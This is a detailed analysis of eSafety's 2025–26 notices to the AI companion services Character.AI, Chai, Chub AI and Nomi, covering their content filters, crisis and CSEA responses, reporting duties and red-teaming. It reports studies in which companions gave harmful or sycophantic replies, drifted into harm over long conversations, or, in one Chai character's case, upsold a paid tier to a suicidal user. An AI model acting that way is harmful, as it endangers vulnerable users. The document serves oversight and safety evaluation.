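A company can screen for harmful material in training data and while its service is running. In initial training, a model learns to write or draw from a very large collection of examples, which its developer can search for harmful material. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, more specialised collection that the company can search in the same way. Once the service is running, the company can check each prompt before the model receives it and each output before the user sees it.

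Prompt and output checks catch different problems. If a user mentions suicide and gets a harmless reply, only a prompt check would alert the service. A model can also answer an innocent message with a sexual scene, which only an output check would stop.

How much of this a company controls depends on where its models come from. eSafety sorted the models into four types:

- **Proprietary:** the company developed the model for its own exclusive use.
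- **Commercial baseline:** another developer released the model, and nobody has modified it since.
- **Commercial fine-tuned:** another developer fine-tuned the model before releasing it.
- **Community fine-tuned:** members of an open-source community fine-tuned the model and shared it.

A company that uses a model made by someone else may not know what was in the model's training data. But it can still fine-tune the model and check prompts and outputs, and eSafety holds it responsible for those checks.

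eSafety did not expect checks on every model. It left out models that companies use only to judge whether other material is safe when it assessed prompts and outputs. It also left out models that only read text aloud when it assessed outputs, on the grounds that the company should already have checked the text.

### Hash matching, blocklists and classifiers

Hash matching finds only known CSEA material, so it matters mainly for images that users upload. Character.AI used PhotoDNA, a hash-matching tool, on uploads to all its image models. Chub AI used a Cloudflare detector and its own tool, but only on some models. Chai did not let users upload images to their chats. Nomi allowed some uploads but had no tool to detect known CSEA material in them. It said that it did not train its models on images and that users could not make the service copy a likeness from an uploaded picture. This may explain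 why an upload would not affect a companion's appearance, but not how Nomi would detect a known abuse image.

A keyword blocklist flags any message that contains a listed word or phrase. It takes little computing power and its results are predictable, but it misses messages whose harm depends on context and can flag harmless messages that use a listed word. Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, tried a list with words such as "suicide", "kill" and "abuse" on 652 conversations, half of them harmful. It flagged only 32% of the harmful conversations, but 95% of those it flagged were harmful.

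Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, caught half of the harmful conversations in the same test. NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit that Broadhurst and colleagues ran with a general language model, caught 93%, but about 18% of its alerts were false. They were comparing these tools with one they had built, and the conversations did not come from companion services. A company's own blocklist could also be much longer than the one tested. Even so, the test gives reason to doubt that a blocklist is enough by itself, and Chub AI had nothing else to detect new CSEA material in prompts.

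A classifier typically estimates how likely a message is to belong to a harmful category, and the company decides how high the estimate must be before the service acts.

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested moderation tools on 900 simulated messages from people in a mental health crisis and 900 ordinary messages about health. OpenAI's tool caught 42% of the crisis messages and raised one false alarm. NVIDIA's caught 76% but raised 220 false alarms. At these rates, if 20 of every 1,000 messages came from someone in crisis, OpenAI's tool would catch about eight of them and raise about one false alarm, while NVIDIA's would catch about 15 and raise roughly 240.

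Most of these researchers worked for Verily, a health technology company that had developed a competing filter. The two general tools also did not cover every kind of crisis in the test. On a second set of 794 messages, each caught about nine in ten, so a tool's error rate depends heavily on the messages it receives. Neither set came from a companion service.

Companion conversations are especially hard to classify because so much of their content is fiction. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested how well 20 language models classified 2,123 conversations that users of the companion service Replika had posted on Reddit. When the models labelled a conversation as sexual, all but one were right at least 80% of the time. Only three reached that level for self-harm and suicide.

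The models also wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations. In one, the user and the companion were making up a scene about a group that had lost its human sacrifice, and some models classified it as physical aggression. But Ren and colleagues had included only conversations that at least four of six screening models had flagged as unsafe. The harmless ones were therefore unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones, so false alarms would probably be rarer in ordinary use.

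### Training data and past conversations

A model can produce CSEA material even if its training data contained none, because generative models combine things they have learned separately. eSafety warns that a model trained on innocent images of children and on adult pornography may still be able to generate CSEA material. The same reasoning applies to a text model that has learned about children from ordinary writing and about sex from adult fiction.

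Developers can go further and remove all images of children. But *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Redmiles and Troncoso, 2025) found that current methods gave limited protection for image models that developers keep private and none for models that anyone can download.

None of the companies reported using hash matching on the training data for their proprietary models. Chai and Nomi said they did not train models on images. Character.AI used classifiers and filters on text. For its other proprietary models, it relied on datasets that it said other companies had already reviewed to remove harmful material.

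Character.AI also reported searching for new CSEA material, self-harm content and pornography in the training data of the proprietary model behind its under-18 version. All but one of its other proprietary models used the same data, so the extra protection for teenagers must have come mostly from later training, filters and the narrower choice of characters.

Chai reported similar searches for all its relevant proprietary models. Nomi said it did no initial training, even for the model it called proprietary, which suggests it had fine-tuned another developer's model.

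Character.AI, Chai and Nomi fine-tuned models on past conversations to tailor replies to individual users and to improve future models for everyone. This can make a companion more engaging, but it can also teach a model to repeat harmful exchanges. Without age checks, the companies could not reliably tell which conversations involved children, so sexual conversations with children could have ended up in the fine-tuning data unless a filter removed them.

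Each of the three companies reported some filtering:

- Character.AI used classifiers and language analysis tools to look for new CSEA material, self-harm content and pornography in the fine-tuning data for all its models.
- Chai used similar tools to remove harmful content before training, and a "Family Friendly Score" to penalise a model for toxic replies during fine-tuning.
- Nomi used a classifier to detect CSEA and self-harm material during reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate or compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. It did not mention pornography.

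These filters may have missed the same harmful material as the checks on live conversations. If a classifier misses a harmful exchange as it happens, the same classifier will probably miss it when the company selects data for fine-tuning.

Chub AI was the only one of the four services that did not train on users' conversations. It fine-tuned 56% of its models on other data and said it had added nothing to that data since 2023. It searched very little of the data for new CSEA material and none of it for self-harm content or pornography.

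### What each company checked

In this table, "not relevant" means that eSafety did not expect a check on those models. The percentages are shares of all the models a company used, unless a row names a narrower group. Some do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| | Chai | Character.AI | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Types of model** | 44% proprietary, 22% commercial baseline, 33% commercial fine-tuned | 33% proprietary, 52% commercial fine-tuned, 15% community fine-tuned | All community fine-tuned | 17% proprietary, 67% commercial baseline, 17% community fine-tuned |
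| **Initial training data, proprietary models only** | Checks on 75%; 25% not relevant | Checks on 79%; 11% used data screened by others; 11% not relevant | No proprietary models | No initial training |
| **Fine-tuning data** | Classifiers, language analysis and a score for toxic replies | Classifiers and language analysis for all models | Checks for new CSEA material on 11%; none for self-harm or pornography | Classifier for CSEA and self-harm material |
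| **Prompts** | Checks on 33%; outside partner responsible for 11%; no checks on 22%; 33% not relevant | Checks on all models | Blocklist for new CSEA material on 56%; no checks for self-harm or pornography | Checks for new CSEA material on 67%, and for self-harm and pornography on 50% |
| **Outputs** | Checks on 22%; no checks on 11%; 67% not relevant | Checks on 89%; 11% not relevant | No checks on 89%; 11% not relevant | Checks for new CSEA material on 50%; eSafety's figures for self-harm and pornography conflict |

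Character.AI reported the most complete coverage. It used classifiers on prompts in the under-18 version, and both classifiers and blocklists on prompts to its other models. It also used classifiers on the outputs of every relevant model.

Chub AI did the least. It chose models it believed were less likely to generate adult content, even though it let users turn explicit content on. It did not check the models' outputs and had no way to verify that they didn't generate adult content. Chub AI told eSafety that it blocked explicit companions in Australia from July 2025. Even if it did, the remaining companions could still have encouraged self-harm without any tool detecting it.

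Nomi's main gap was in its proprietary model. eSafety found that Nomi did not check prompts to this model for self-harm or pornography, or its outputs for pornography. Nomi could not rely on its users being adults, though a company might reasonably want to allow most sexual conversation in a service built around sexual and emotional role-play between adults.

For all the relevant models it hosted itself, Chai checked outputs with what it called a reward model, which scores replies. A score can steer a service towards a safer reply, but the published summary does not make clear whether Chai blocked replies that scored badly. For the model it did not host, Chai said its outside partner checked prompts but not outputs.

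eSafety also asked about sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive, negative or neutral and can help a service notice that a user is becoming distressed. None of the four used it. Chai called it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling", since a character in a sad story may sound distressed when the user is not. It said it classified what the user was trying to achieve in the conversation instead. Character.AI compared prompts with a list of terms related to suicide and self-harm, and said it was developing a form of sentiment analysis. The method would in any case do little to detect sexual conversations with children, because a child may sound perfectly cheerful in one.

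Nomi argued that it did not need a separate tool because a well-trained language model learns to recognise distress and respond with empathy. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) offers some support for this. The study examined 20,000 sessions with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, which ran alongside a separate classifier for suicide and self-harm. Clinicians found 80 sessions with such content that the classifier had missed. The chatbot's own response also fell short in only three cases.

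But according to *Beyond Simulations*, Ash's developers had trained it on psychotherapy data and expert annotations to recognise and respond to these risks. They also kept the classifier, which used a fast model to flag possible cases and a slower one to confirm them. The result shows that a chatbot can detect risks that a classifier misses, but it is poor evidence that a companion trained for role-play does not need a classifier.

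### How many models the percentages represent

eSafety did not publish how many models each company used, but the percentages suggest that three of the four had fewer than ten. With so few models, only certain percentages are possible. One model out of nine is 11%, for example, while one out of eight is 13% and one out of ten is 10%. The published figures fit about nine models at Chai, nine at Chub AI, six at Nomi and 27 at Character.AI. These totals are an inference, and some are firmer than others.

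**Chai** said that it did not host one of its proprietary models, and eSafety reported that Chai did not host 11% of its models. This implies that Chai had nine models in total. The shares of each type then correspond to four proprietary models, two commercial baseline models and three commercial fine-tuned ones.

**Character.AI** had one proprietary model that did not share the others' training data. If this model is the 11% of proprietary models that used data screened by others, the company had nine proprietary models. These made up a third of its models, so it had 27 in total. eSafety reported checks on the training data for 79% of the proprietary models, but seven of nine is 78%. The difference may be a rounding adjustment or a small mistake, as the three shares in that row add up to 101%.

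**Nomi** reported shares of 17%, 67% and 17%, which fit one, four and one out of six, or two, eight and two out of twelve. Six is more likely because eSafety refers in places to Nomi's "proprietary model" in the singular.

**Chub AI**'s model count is the least certain. Nine is the smallest number that fits all its percentages, but 18 or 27 would fit too. eSafety wrote that Chub AI had fine-tuned 56% of its models and had searched the fine-tuning data for new CSEA material on "11% of these models". If Chub AI had nine models, it fine-tuned five of them, and no whole number out of five comes to 11%. The figure makes more sense as one of all nine models, which would mean Chub AI searched the data for one of the five it had fine-tuned.

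On these counts, Chai did not check the outputs of one model, which was hosted by the outside partner. Only three of Chai's nine models needed this check, so the 11% in the table represents a third of the relevant models. For the same reason, Chai's 22% and Character.AI's 89% are not directly comparable. Chai checked two of its three relevant models, and Character.AI checked all 24 of its relevant models.

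Chai also had two models with no checks on prompts. eSafety reports this in the body of its findings but not in its opening summary, which names only Chub AI and Nomi as having gaps on prompts. Three of Chai's models seem to have been audio models, since eSafety counted them as relevant for prompts but not for outputs. One or both of the unchecked models could have been among these three, so the gap may have mattered less than it appears.

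eSafety's results on initial training data cover only the services' proprietary models. Of about 51 models across the four services, 37 came from other developers, so eSafety could learn little about initial training.

Calculations of this kind cannot show how many conversations went unchecked, because eSafety did not publish how much each model was used. A company might use one model for nearly all its chats and another for an occasional image. If most Nomi users talked to its proprietary model, a gap in that one model out of six could have affected most conversations on the service. The missing output checks on the model that Chai's partner hosted would have affected very few conversations if almost nobody used it.

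### The contradiction over Nomi's outputs

eSafety gives two incompatible accounts of how Nomi checked its models' outputs. In the text of the report, it states that Nomi had no tools to detect self-harm material on 17% of its models and none to detect pornography on 33%. In the written description of the accompanying chart, it gives the shares without tools as 83% and 67%. It seems that someone swapped the models that had checks with those that didn't.

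If Nomi had six models, it failed to check either one or five of them for self-harm, and either two or four for pornography, depending on which account is right. The share not checked for new CSEA material is 50% in both accounts, so that figure is not in doubt, but it can't be used to tell which account is right about the others.

The chart description implies that Nomi checked outputs for new CSEA material on half its models, for pornography on a third and for self-harm on a sixth, but the text gives the reverse order. The text's order would be surprising because Nomi's tools otherwise focused on CSEA material, and it checked prompts for new CSEA material on more models than for self-harm or pornography. This makes the chart description somewhat more plausible, but the evidence is weak because Nomi may have used different tools on prompts and outputs for reasons it did not explain.

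eSafety does not appear to have corrected the discrepancy. Both versions were still in the report on 23 May 2026. In a parliamentary brief dated 15 April 2026, part of eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026), staff repeated the finding that Nomi had not monitored all its relevant models. They gave no percentages and did not mention a correction. That general finding holds on either account, because Nomi left at least one model unchecked for each of the three kinds of material.

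### How well the tools worked

None of these percentages measures how well a tool worked. A company that ran a poor blocklist on every model would get a higher score for coverage than one that ran an excellent classifier on half of them. eSafety asked each company for the error rate of every tool and for its confidence score, which estimates how likely a particular classification is to be correct. It got few usable answers:

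- Chub AI had neither figure for any of its tools.
- Nomi said it had once had figures for some tools but had stopped recording them over a year earlier. For others, it did not know.
- Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low, and gave no confidence scores.
- Character.AI said its methods did not translate into these two figures. It measured the precision and recall of its tools instead, meaning the share of their alerts that were right and the share of harmful material they caught. It also tested how common harmful material was on the service and tracked how much its classifiers filtered.

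Character.AI's metrics would be more useful than a single error rate. If 1% of messages are harmful, a tool that never flags anything has an error rate of only 1%, but its recall is zero because it misses every harmful message. eSafety did not publish Character.AI's results, so outsiders cannot use them to judge the company's classifiers.

Independent tests, including the one by ParentsTogether Action, suggest that services with full coverage can still fail often. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Character.AI with nine simulated users in 25 scenarios. They judged 35.7% of the replies in 1,586 exchanges to be harmful.

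The scenarios behind that figure included users with harmful beliefs or an intention to do something risky, and the harm usually came from a companion that supported or mirrored them without question. A classifier trained to find sexual content or instructions for self-harm could easily pass a warm, agreeable reply. The figure therefore does not mean that Character.AI's classifiers missed a third of the material they were meant to catch.

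The length of a conversation also matters, as Common Sense Media had found. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten general language models play companions while another model posed as a user and pushed them towards harmful behaviour. On average, 10% of conversations turned harmful when the companion replied only once, and 28% when it replied seven times. In 84% of the seven-reply conversations that turned harmful, the first harmful reply came after the opening one, so a company that tested its safeguards only on single exchanges would miss most of these failures.

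Liao and colleagues then tested whether existing safety classifiers could detect the harmful replies. Llama Guard correctly classified 49% of the examples as safe or unsafe, less than the 62% it would have got by calling them all unsafe. The test was hard for a general classifier, as it included harms such as a companion being unfaithful to the user, and an AI model had supplied the labels. But even when given the study's definitions, the classifiers also did badly on self-harm, which general safety tools are supposed to cover.

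## What the services did when they found a problem, July to September 2025

eSafety found that Character.AI was the only one of the four services to direct users to help when they mentioned self-harm. Chub AI, which had the fewest checks, responded most firmly to CSEA material. It reported deleting the accounts of users whose prompts contained abuse images and passing the images to an enforcement authority.

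The table shows what each service did when a user mentioned self-harm and when a user asked for CSEA material. NCMEC, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, receives companies' reports of child sexual exploitation. "None reported" means that eSafety's summary mentions no such action by the company.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-harm: warning** | Pop-up if it filtered a reply | Reply calling the message inappropriate | None | Told to stop, if asking for an image |
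| **Self-harm: crisis support** | Directed users to help | eSafety found none; Chai said it gave resources | None | None |
| **CSEA: warning** | Pop-up if it filtered a reply; another for under-18s who asked for new material | Refusal and condemnation, but no warning about criminality | Message about criminality, for images | Told to stop, if asking for an image; no warning about criminality |
| **CSEA: account** | Banned or suspended only if new material appeared in an output | None reported for prompts | Deleted, for images | Seven-day suspension for repeated attempts |
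| **CSEA: NCMEC or police** | NCMEC for known material, but not for new | None reported | Enforcement authority, for images | None reported |

None of the four reported suspending an account or calling the police because a user mentioned self-harm, and none reported offering support to users who asked for CSEA material.

### When a user mentioned self-harm

When a prompt matched Character.AI's list of terms about suicide and self-harm, the company referred the user to sources of help. In the under-18 version, a classifier also read the model's replies and could trigger the same referral. A list misses anyone who uses other words, as ParentsTogether Action's 13-year-old persona did when she switched to slang. Character.AI also ran classifiers on prompts, but eSafety mentions only the list as a trigger for referrals based on prompts.

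Help can also come late. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, therapists assessed seven chatbots' replies to a scenario involving suicidal thoughts. Only three chatbots gave a specific phone number. The Character.AI chatbot suggested a suicide prevention hotline, but not until two messages after the user had indicated suicidal thoughts.

When Nomi detected a request for an image involving self-harm, it told the user to stop and kept the prompt for later red-teaming. In ordinary conversation, Nomi relied on the AI companion to detect distress and respond well. Chub AI had no tool to detect self-harm in prompts, did not mention self-harm in its terms of service and took no action on self-harm.

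### Whether Chai offered help

eSafety's account of Chai is hard to reconcile with itself. Among its key findings, it states that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in a prompt. Later in the same report, it relays Chai's statement that a different model took over when a classifier detected an intention to self-harm. According to Chai, this replacement model provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm".

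The most likely explanation is timing. eSafety lists the real-time redirection of harmful prompts among the improvements Chai had made, or intended to make, since receiving the notice. In its answer about red-teaming, Chai also said it was "rolling out" a system to refuse and redirect messages about self-harm and CSEA material. If the replacement model began giving resources only after 30 September, both statements could be true. But eSafety describes the model in the past tense among its findings for the reporting period, and does not say when it started.

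eSafety may also not have counted what Chai called "resources" as directing someone to help. A list of coping techniques, for instance, wouldn't put the user in touch with anyone. Chai also had no checks on prompts to some of its models, so the replacement model could not have taken over in every case.

There is little independent evidence on this point. *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* tested an "AI Psychologist" character hosted on Chai. When the tester expressed suicidal thoughts, the character asked them to promise not to attempt suicide, a technique without good evidence, and suggested upgrading to a paid tier to discuss the thoughts further. At least one Chai character therefore handled a crisis badly, but testing one character isn't enough to establish what the whole service did between July and September. The safest reading of eSafety's finding is that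 Chai had not shown it had a working referral system in those months.

Even a working replacement model might not have helped much, because it told users that their message was inappropriate for the service. Judd and Vaz (2025) warn in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* that a chatbot that withdraws when a user shows signs of suicide risk may leave the user feeling dismissed and less willing to seek help. Chai seems to have responded to users who might be suicidal with much the same mechanism it used for requests for CSEA material, where a refusal makes sense.

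### The dispute over sentiment analysis

None of the four services used sentiment analysis. eSafety's main argument for it was that a conversation can drift towards self-harm without containing a word that a blocklist would catch. It argued that a suitably fine-tuned language model can interpret context, recognise coded language and detect when a conversation starts to become harmful. The service could then give safer replies, stop the chat or alert its safety staff.

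eSafety offered little evidence for this. The only outside research it cited in that part of its report was a 2021 survey of methods for detecting cyberbullying. The tool it described also does much more than sort text into positive, negative and neutral, its own definition of the term. A model that recognises coded references to suicide is closer to the "intent classification" that Chai said it used instead. To some extent, Chai and eSafety were arguing about a name.

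On that narrow definition, Chai had a point about fiction, but mood is a poor guide to suicide risk outside fiction too. *Beyond Simulations* used a language model to review conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash, with instructions to distinguish suicidal thoughts from general distress or frustration. The instructions describe false alarms as "deeply harmful", but also warn that people at risk may hint at their thoughts, play them down or deny them. A sentiment tool can detect very little when a user calmly denies that anything is wrong.

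Chai's alternative has the same problem, however. A teenager may express their own feelings through a character, and an intent classifier then has to distinguish those feelings from fiction.

An older test of companion apps gives reason to doubt Nomi's claim that a well-trained model needs no separate tool. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that experimenters sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five apps and judged over half the replies unhelpful or risky.

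A review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found that newer models respond significantly better to explicit statements in simulated conversations with young people. But it cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which a chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time to a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. Judd and Vaz found that OLMo-2-32b, an openly available model, became less likely to invite further conversation as the user showed more signs of risk, which is the opposite of what clinicians recommend.

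None of this research tested Nomi's own model, which may have been better. But eSafety published no measurements from Nomi to support the claim.

*Risk and Refusal* (2026) tested an OpenAI model on Reddit posts that expressed suicidal thoughts and scored its replies against a 29-item checklist. With no extra help, 37.7% of the replies had at least one fault that the checklist classed as inattention. Telling the model that the post carried a suicide risk raised the figure to 55.1%. Giving it guidance on how to respond instead lowered the figure to 1.2%, and also telling it about the risk made no further difference.

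So a detector that only tells a companion its user is at risk could make the reply worse. Nomi might have gained more from good instructions than from a new detector. But a service still has to detect the risk before it can show a helpline or alert its staff, and it can't rely on the companion's reply to do either. The posts were also written for Reddit, so the result may not apply to a long role-play with a companion.

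### When a user asked for CSEA material

Character.AI did not ban or suspend users just for asking for new CSEA material, but it did if its model produced the material and a classifier caught it in the output. The same request could therefore have different consequences for different users, depending on the model's response.

Character.AI reported known CSEA material in prompts to NCMEC, but not new material. One possible reason is that a match with a database of confirmed images is strong evidence, while a classifier may wrongly flag fiction, and a mistaken report could bring an innocent person to the attention of the police.

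Over-reporting also makes investigators' work harder. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn describes how Amazon sent NCMEC 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025 after scanning its AI training data. Amazon had deliberately set the scan to catch too much, so many of the matches were false, and it gave NCMEC almost no detail about them.

This is usually handled with human review, and Character.AI had moderators who could have checked the classifier's alerts before sending a report. Other companies do report requests for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI, for example, reports both requests and uploads to NCMEC, according to TechStory's *OpenAI Reports Record Surge in Child Exploitation Flags for 2025*.

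Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly tried to prompt for CSEA material, after which they could presumably return to the same companion. eSafety said this was not appropriate action on unlawful material. Nomi's terms of service referred to unlawful material but did not specifically forbid using the service to generate CSEA material.

Chai said that when a user reported CSEA images, it removed them and banned the account responsible. That would do little about private text conversations, which other users could not see. Chub AI also described a firm response, but only to images. eSafety does not say what Chub AI did when its blocklist caught a written request.

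eSafety worded one finding more strongly in its publicity than in its report. The report says that neither Chai nor Nomi "stated" that they reported CSEA material to NCMEC or an enforcement authority. In its press release, eSafety said that they did not report it. The first version is safer, because a company's silence in an answer does not prove that it never made a report.

### The legal duties to report

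Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, an online provider must report to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible once it has "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence involving child pornography, the sex trafficking of a child or the online enticement of a child. A provider may also report a child pornography offence that may be planned or imminent, but does not have to. For a service with fewer than 100 million monthly users, the maximum fine for knowingly and wilfully failing to make a required report is US$600,000 the first time and US$850,000 after that.

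The reporting duty has two large gaps for AI companions. Federal law defines child pornography by images, so a purely written sexual scene about a child, which is CSEA material in Australia, would not normally trigger that part of the duty. The law also doesn't require providers to monitor users or search for offences, so a company that doesn't look may never find anything it has to report.

The law also doesn't set a standard for what a report contains. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* names Character Technologies among 12 companies that each made at least 100 reports that year, more than half of which lacked enough information to show where the offence had occurred. Without a location, NCMEC can't refer a report to a particular local police force. By early 2026, NCMEC had seen significant improvements from three of the 12 companies, but not from Character Technologies.

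Australia's rules go further. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) took effect in December 2024 and applies to services used in Australia, wherever the company is based. Its strictest provisions on AI cover services that people could use to generate illegal or highly explicit material, unless the company's controls make that risk immaterial. A service in this category must, among other things:

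- notify a recognised organisation, such as NCMEC, when it becomes aware of CSEA material that it believes is new
- report CSEA material to the police, or as the law otherwise requires, if it believes the material is evidence of a serious and immediate threat to someone in Australia
- close the account of a user who repeatedly breaks its terms on CSEA material, and stop that person from opening another
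- warn users who specifically seek images of child sexual abuse about the risk and criminality of accessing them.

Character.AI reported known material, which the notification rule does not expressly cover, but not new material, which the rule does cover. This does not prove a breach, because Character.AI's answers described its service worldwide, while the standard protects users in Australia. A brief request for CSEA material also may not count as such material itself.

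Nomi's seven-day suspensions are harder to reconcile with the standard, which requires companies to close the accounts of repeat offenders. But that requirement applies to users who repeatedly break terms prohibiting CSEA material, and Nomi's terms did not specifically prohibit it. The omission is a separate problem, because the standard requires such a prohibition. eSafety did not say in its report that either company had broken the standard.

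### Staff and confirmed user reports

Services need staff to check automated decisions, hear appeals and deal with urgent cases. On 30 September 2025, Character.AI had 37 people in this work, which the industry calls trust and safety. Sixteen were moderators, 11 of them contractors. Five were engineers who spent at least half their time on safety, and the other 16 had other safety roles. Chai reported 6.5, counting moderators and engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety. Chai seems to have counted part-time work as a fraction, so the two totals may not be directly comparable.

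Chub AI and Nomi had no staff dedicated to safety. Nomi said that its seven staff shared the work. The Australian standard requires a company to have, or have access to, enough skilled people to comply at all times, but it sets no minimum number. eSafety thought that even Character.AI had limited numbers of safety staff for a service of its size.

The companies also told eSafety how many reports from users or other sources worldwide they had confirmed as breaches of their terms of service.

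| Confirmed reports, July to September 2025 | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 3,164 | 504 | Not covered by its terms | 0 |
| CSEA material | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Self-harm | 642 | 28 | Not covered by its terms | 2 |

Character.AI's total comes to about 333 reports for each of its 16 moderators over three months, or fewer than four a day. The total excludes reports that the company investigated and rejected, so it may understate the moderators' workload.

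The difference between Character.AI's 1,527 CSEA reports and Nomi's two doesn't show that Nomi was safer. Character.AI had far more users. In eSafety's survey, about 17 times as many Australian children had used Character.AI as had used Nomi, though very few respondents had used Nomi. Character.AI's report count was more than 700 times Nomi's, so the number of users probably explains only part of the difference.

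Much of the rest may come from who could complain. Nomi users could not share their companions, so the only person likely to see CSEA material on the service was the one who had asked for it, who had strong reason not to report it. Character.AI users could come across characters that others had made and report them. Someone at the company also had to confirm each report as a breach of its terms. Nomi had no dedicated staff for this, and its terms did not specifically prohibit generating CSEA material.

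The number of reports depends heavily on who is looking for harmful content. All 47 of Chub AI's CSEA reports came from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise in such content, and all concerned drawings. NCMEC similarly warns that its own statistics do not indicate how much or how little exploitation is taking place on a particular platform. Character.AI's high count therefore does not show that it was better at finding abuse.

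### Red-teaming and the changes that followed

All four companies said they did some red-teaming. Character.AI reported regularly testing every model in production, and Chai reported testing each model before release and its whole platform between releases. Chub AI and Nomi tested only some of their models. eSafety regards testing every model as best practice, but accepts that a company may lack the skills, money or staff to do it.

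Testing for CSEA material also carries a legal risk in the United States, where a company that tries to make its model generate sexual images of children risks prosecution, even if it wants to fix the problem. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports a proposal from Stanford researchers for a legal safe harbour for such tests. The Australian standard requires the AI services it covers to test their models regularly for this risk and fix what they find. The US legal risk does not give companies a reason to skip tests for self-harm.

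eSafety did not publish how many prompts the companies tried or how often their models failed. A more systematic test would record both. For example, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used ten simulated users whose risk of suicide ranged from none to immediate, and who differed in how openly they disclosed it. The researchers generated 90 conversations with three general-purpose chatbots. Their rating form identifies the first thing that went wrong in each conversation, so a developer knows what to fix.

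The companies described what they had changed after red-teaming:

- **Character.AI** retrained its classifiers, identified new ones, updated its safety policies and gave its models further training to follow them.
- **Chai** retrained its safety classifiers and improved its moderation of prompts. It also tracked how often users talked about prohibited topics.
- **Nomi** adjusted its system prompts to filter CSEA material better and held back models that failed its self-harm checks. It said that thousands of beta testers, people who try a product before its general release, had tested its proprietary model for both kinds of material.
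- **Chub AI** made no changes based on red-teaming during the reporting period.

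## The March 2026 report, its limits, and what the companies changed

On 24 March 2026, eSafety published its summary of the four companies' answers, with a press release that made claims that went beyond those answers. By then, Chub AI had left Australia, Character.AI had stopped under-18s from chatting with its characters, and Australians had to pay to chat on Chai.

### How the press release compares with the report

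eSafety opened the release by claiming that popular companions were failing to protect Australian children from sexually explicit content. The companies' answers support a narrower claim. They show that children could get into services capable of producing such content, and that some models had no filter for it. They don't show how many Australian children saw any.

Commissioner Inman Grant described a wave of companions, "some even going as far as encouraging self-harm and suicide". None of the published answers describes a chatbot doing this, and eSafety did not test the chatbots for it. She had grounds for the remark, since American lawsuits and tests had produced examples. But most of those examples concerned Character.AI, the only company of the four that eSafety credited with referring users to help.

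The release was also imprecise about warnings. It said "most" of the companions did not warn users that accessing or creating CSEA material could be a crime, but the report names only two of the four, Chai and Nomi. Character.AI could arguably be a third, because the pop-ups it described told users to follow its rules and did not mention the law, but eSafety did not list it. MLex's *AI chatbots fail to protect children from online harm, Australian regulator says* (2026) repeated the word "most" in a summary for subscribers.

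Some coverage departed further from the report. The Sydney Morning Herald's *The AI Chatbots ‘Entrapping’ Australian Children Through Sexual Content* (2026) presented the Commissioner's remark about suicide as a finding of the report. It also stated that almost 80% of Australian children used companion bots. In eSafety's survey, 79% had ever used either a companion or an assistant, and only 8% had used a companion. Biometric Update reported that Chub AI and Nomi had failed to warn users about CSEA material or report it. eSafety had criticised Chai and Nomi for this, and Chub AI had said it did both when it found abuse images.

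*AI Companion Chatbots Expose Australian Children to Harmful Content* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, called the harms "realized and documented" and included exposure to CSEA material among them. The OECD warns readers not to treat these entries as its official view. eSafety had documented a lack of safeguards but had not traced an injury to any of the four services.

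### How experts and the companies reacted

Published reactions targeted the companies and governments more than eSafety. Joel Pearson, who researches AI at the University of New South Wales, told The Sydney Morning Herald that companions are designed to form a tight bond with children to keep them coming back, and he wanted all companions restricted to adults. Michael Salter, a criminologist who heads the Australasian branch of the child-safety institute Childlight, said that sexualised chatbots were warping some children's sexual development and that governments should move faster than they had on social media. Neither claim is based on the companies' answers, which barely cover emotional attachment or children's development.

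Alena Radina, a media researcher writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), thought the report had returned responsibility to the technology companies, now that eSafety had binding codes to enforce. None of the three questioned eSafety's method.

The Sydney Morning Herald asked all four companies for comment and none responded. On LinkedIn, Inman Grant was more positive about Character.AI than her press release might suggest, singling it out for "taking important steps to uplift its safety practices", according to Biometric Update.

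### What the companies' answers can establish

eSafety set out the main limits at the end of its report. It summarised the answers instead of publishing them in full, withheld some sensitive details, and did no technical tests or independent research to check what the companies said. It also declined to judge how well their tools worked.

The companies' admissions are still good evidence, because a company that tells a regulator it has no filter invites bad publicity and possibly enforcement, so it has little reason to invent the gap. Chub AI said it had no output checks, so nobody needs to test them. The same reasoning applies to Nomi's admission that it had no dedicated safety staff, and to Chai's that it took no action against users it found to be too young.

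A company's claim to have a safeguard is weaker evidence, because it makes the company look good. The legal duty to answer truthfully makes the claim somewhat more credible, but a safeguard can exist without working well.

The companies' answers and tests of their chatbots are most useful together. A tester who gets a harmful reply can't tell whether the company had no filter or one that failed, and a company that reports having a filter may never have measured how often it fails. There was very little testing of Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to compare with the companies' answers.

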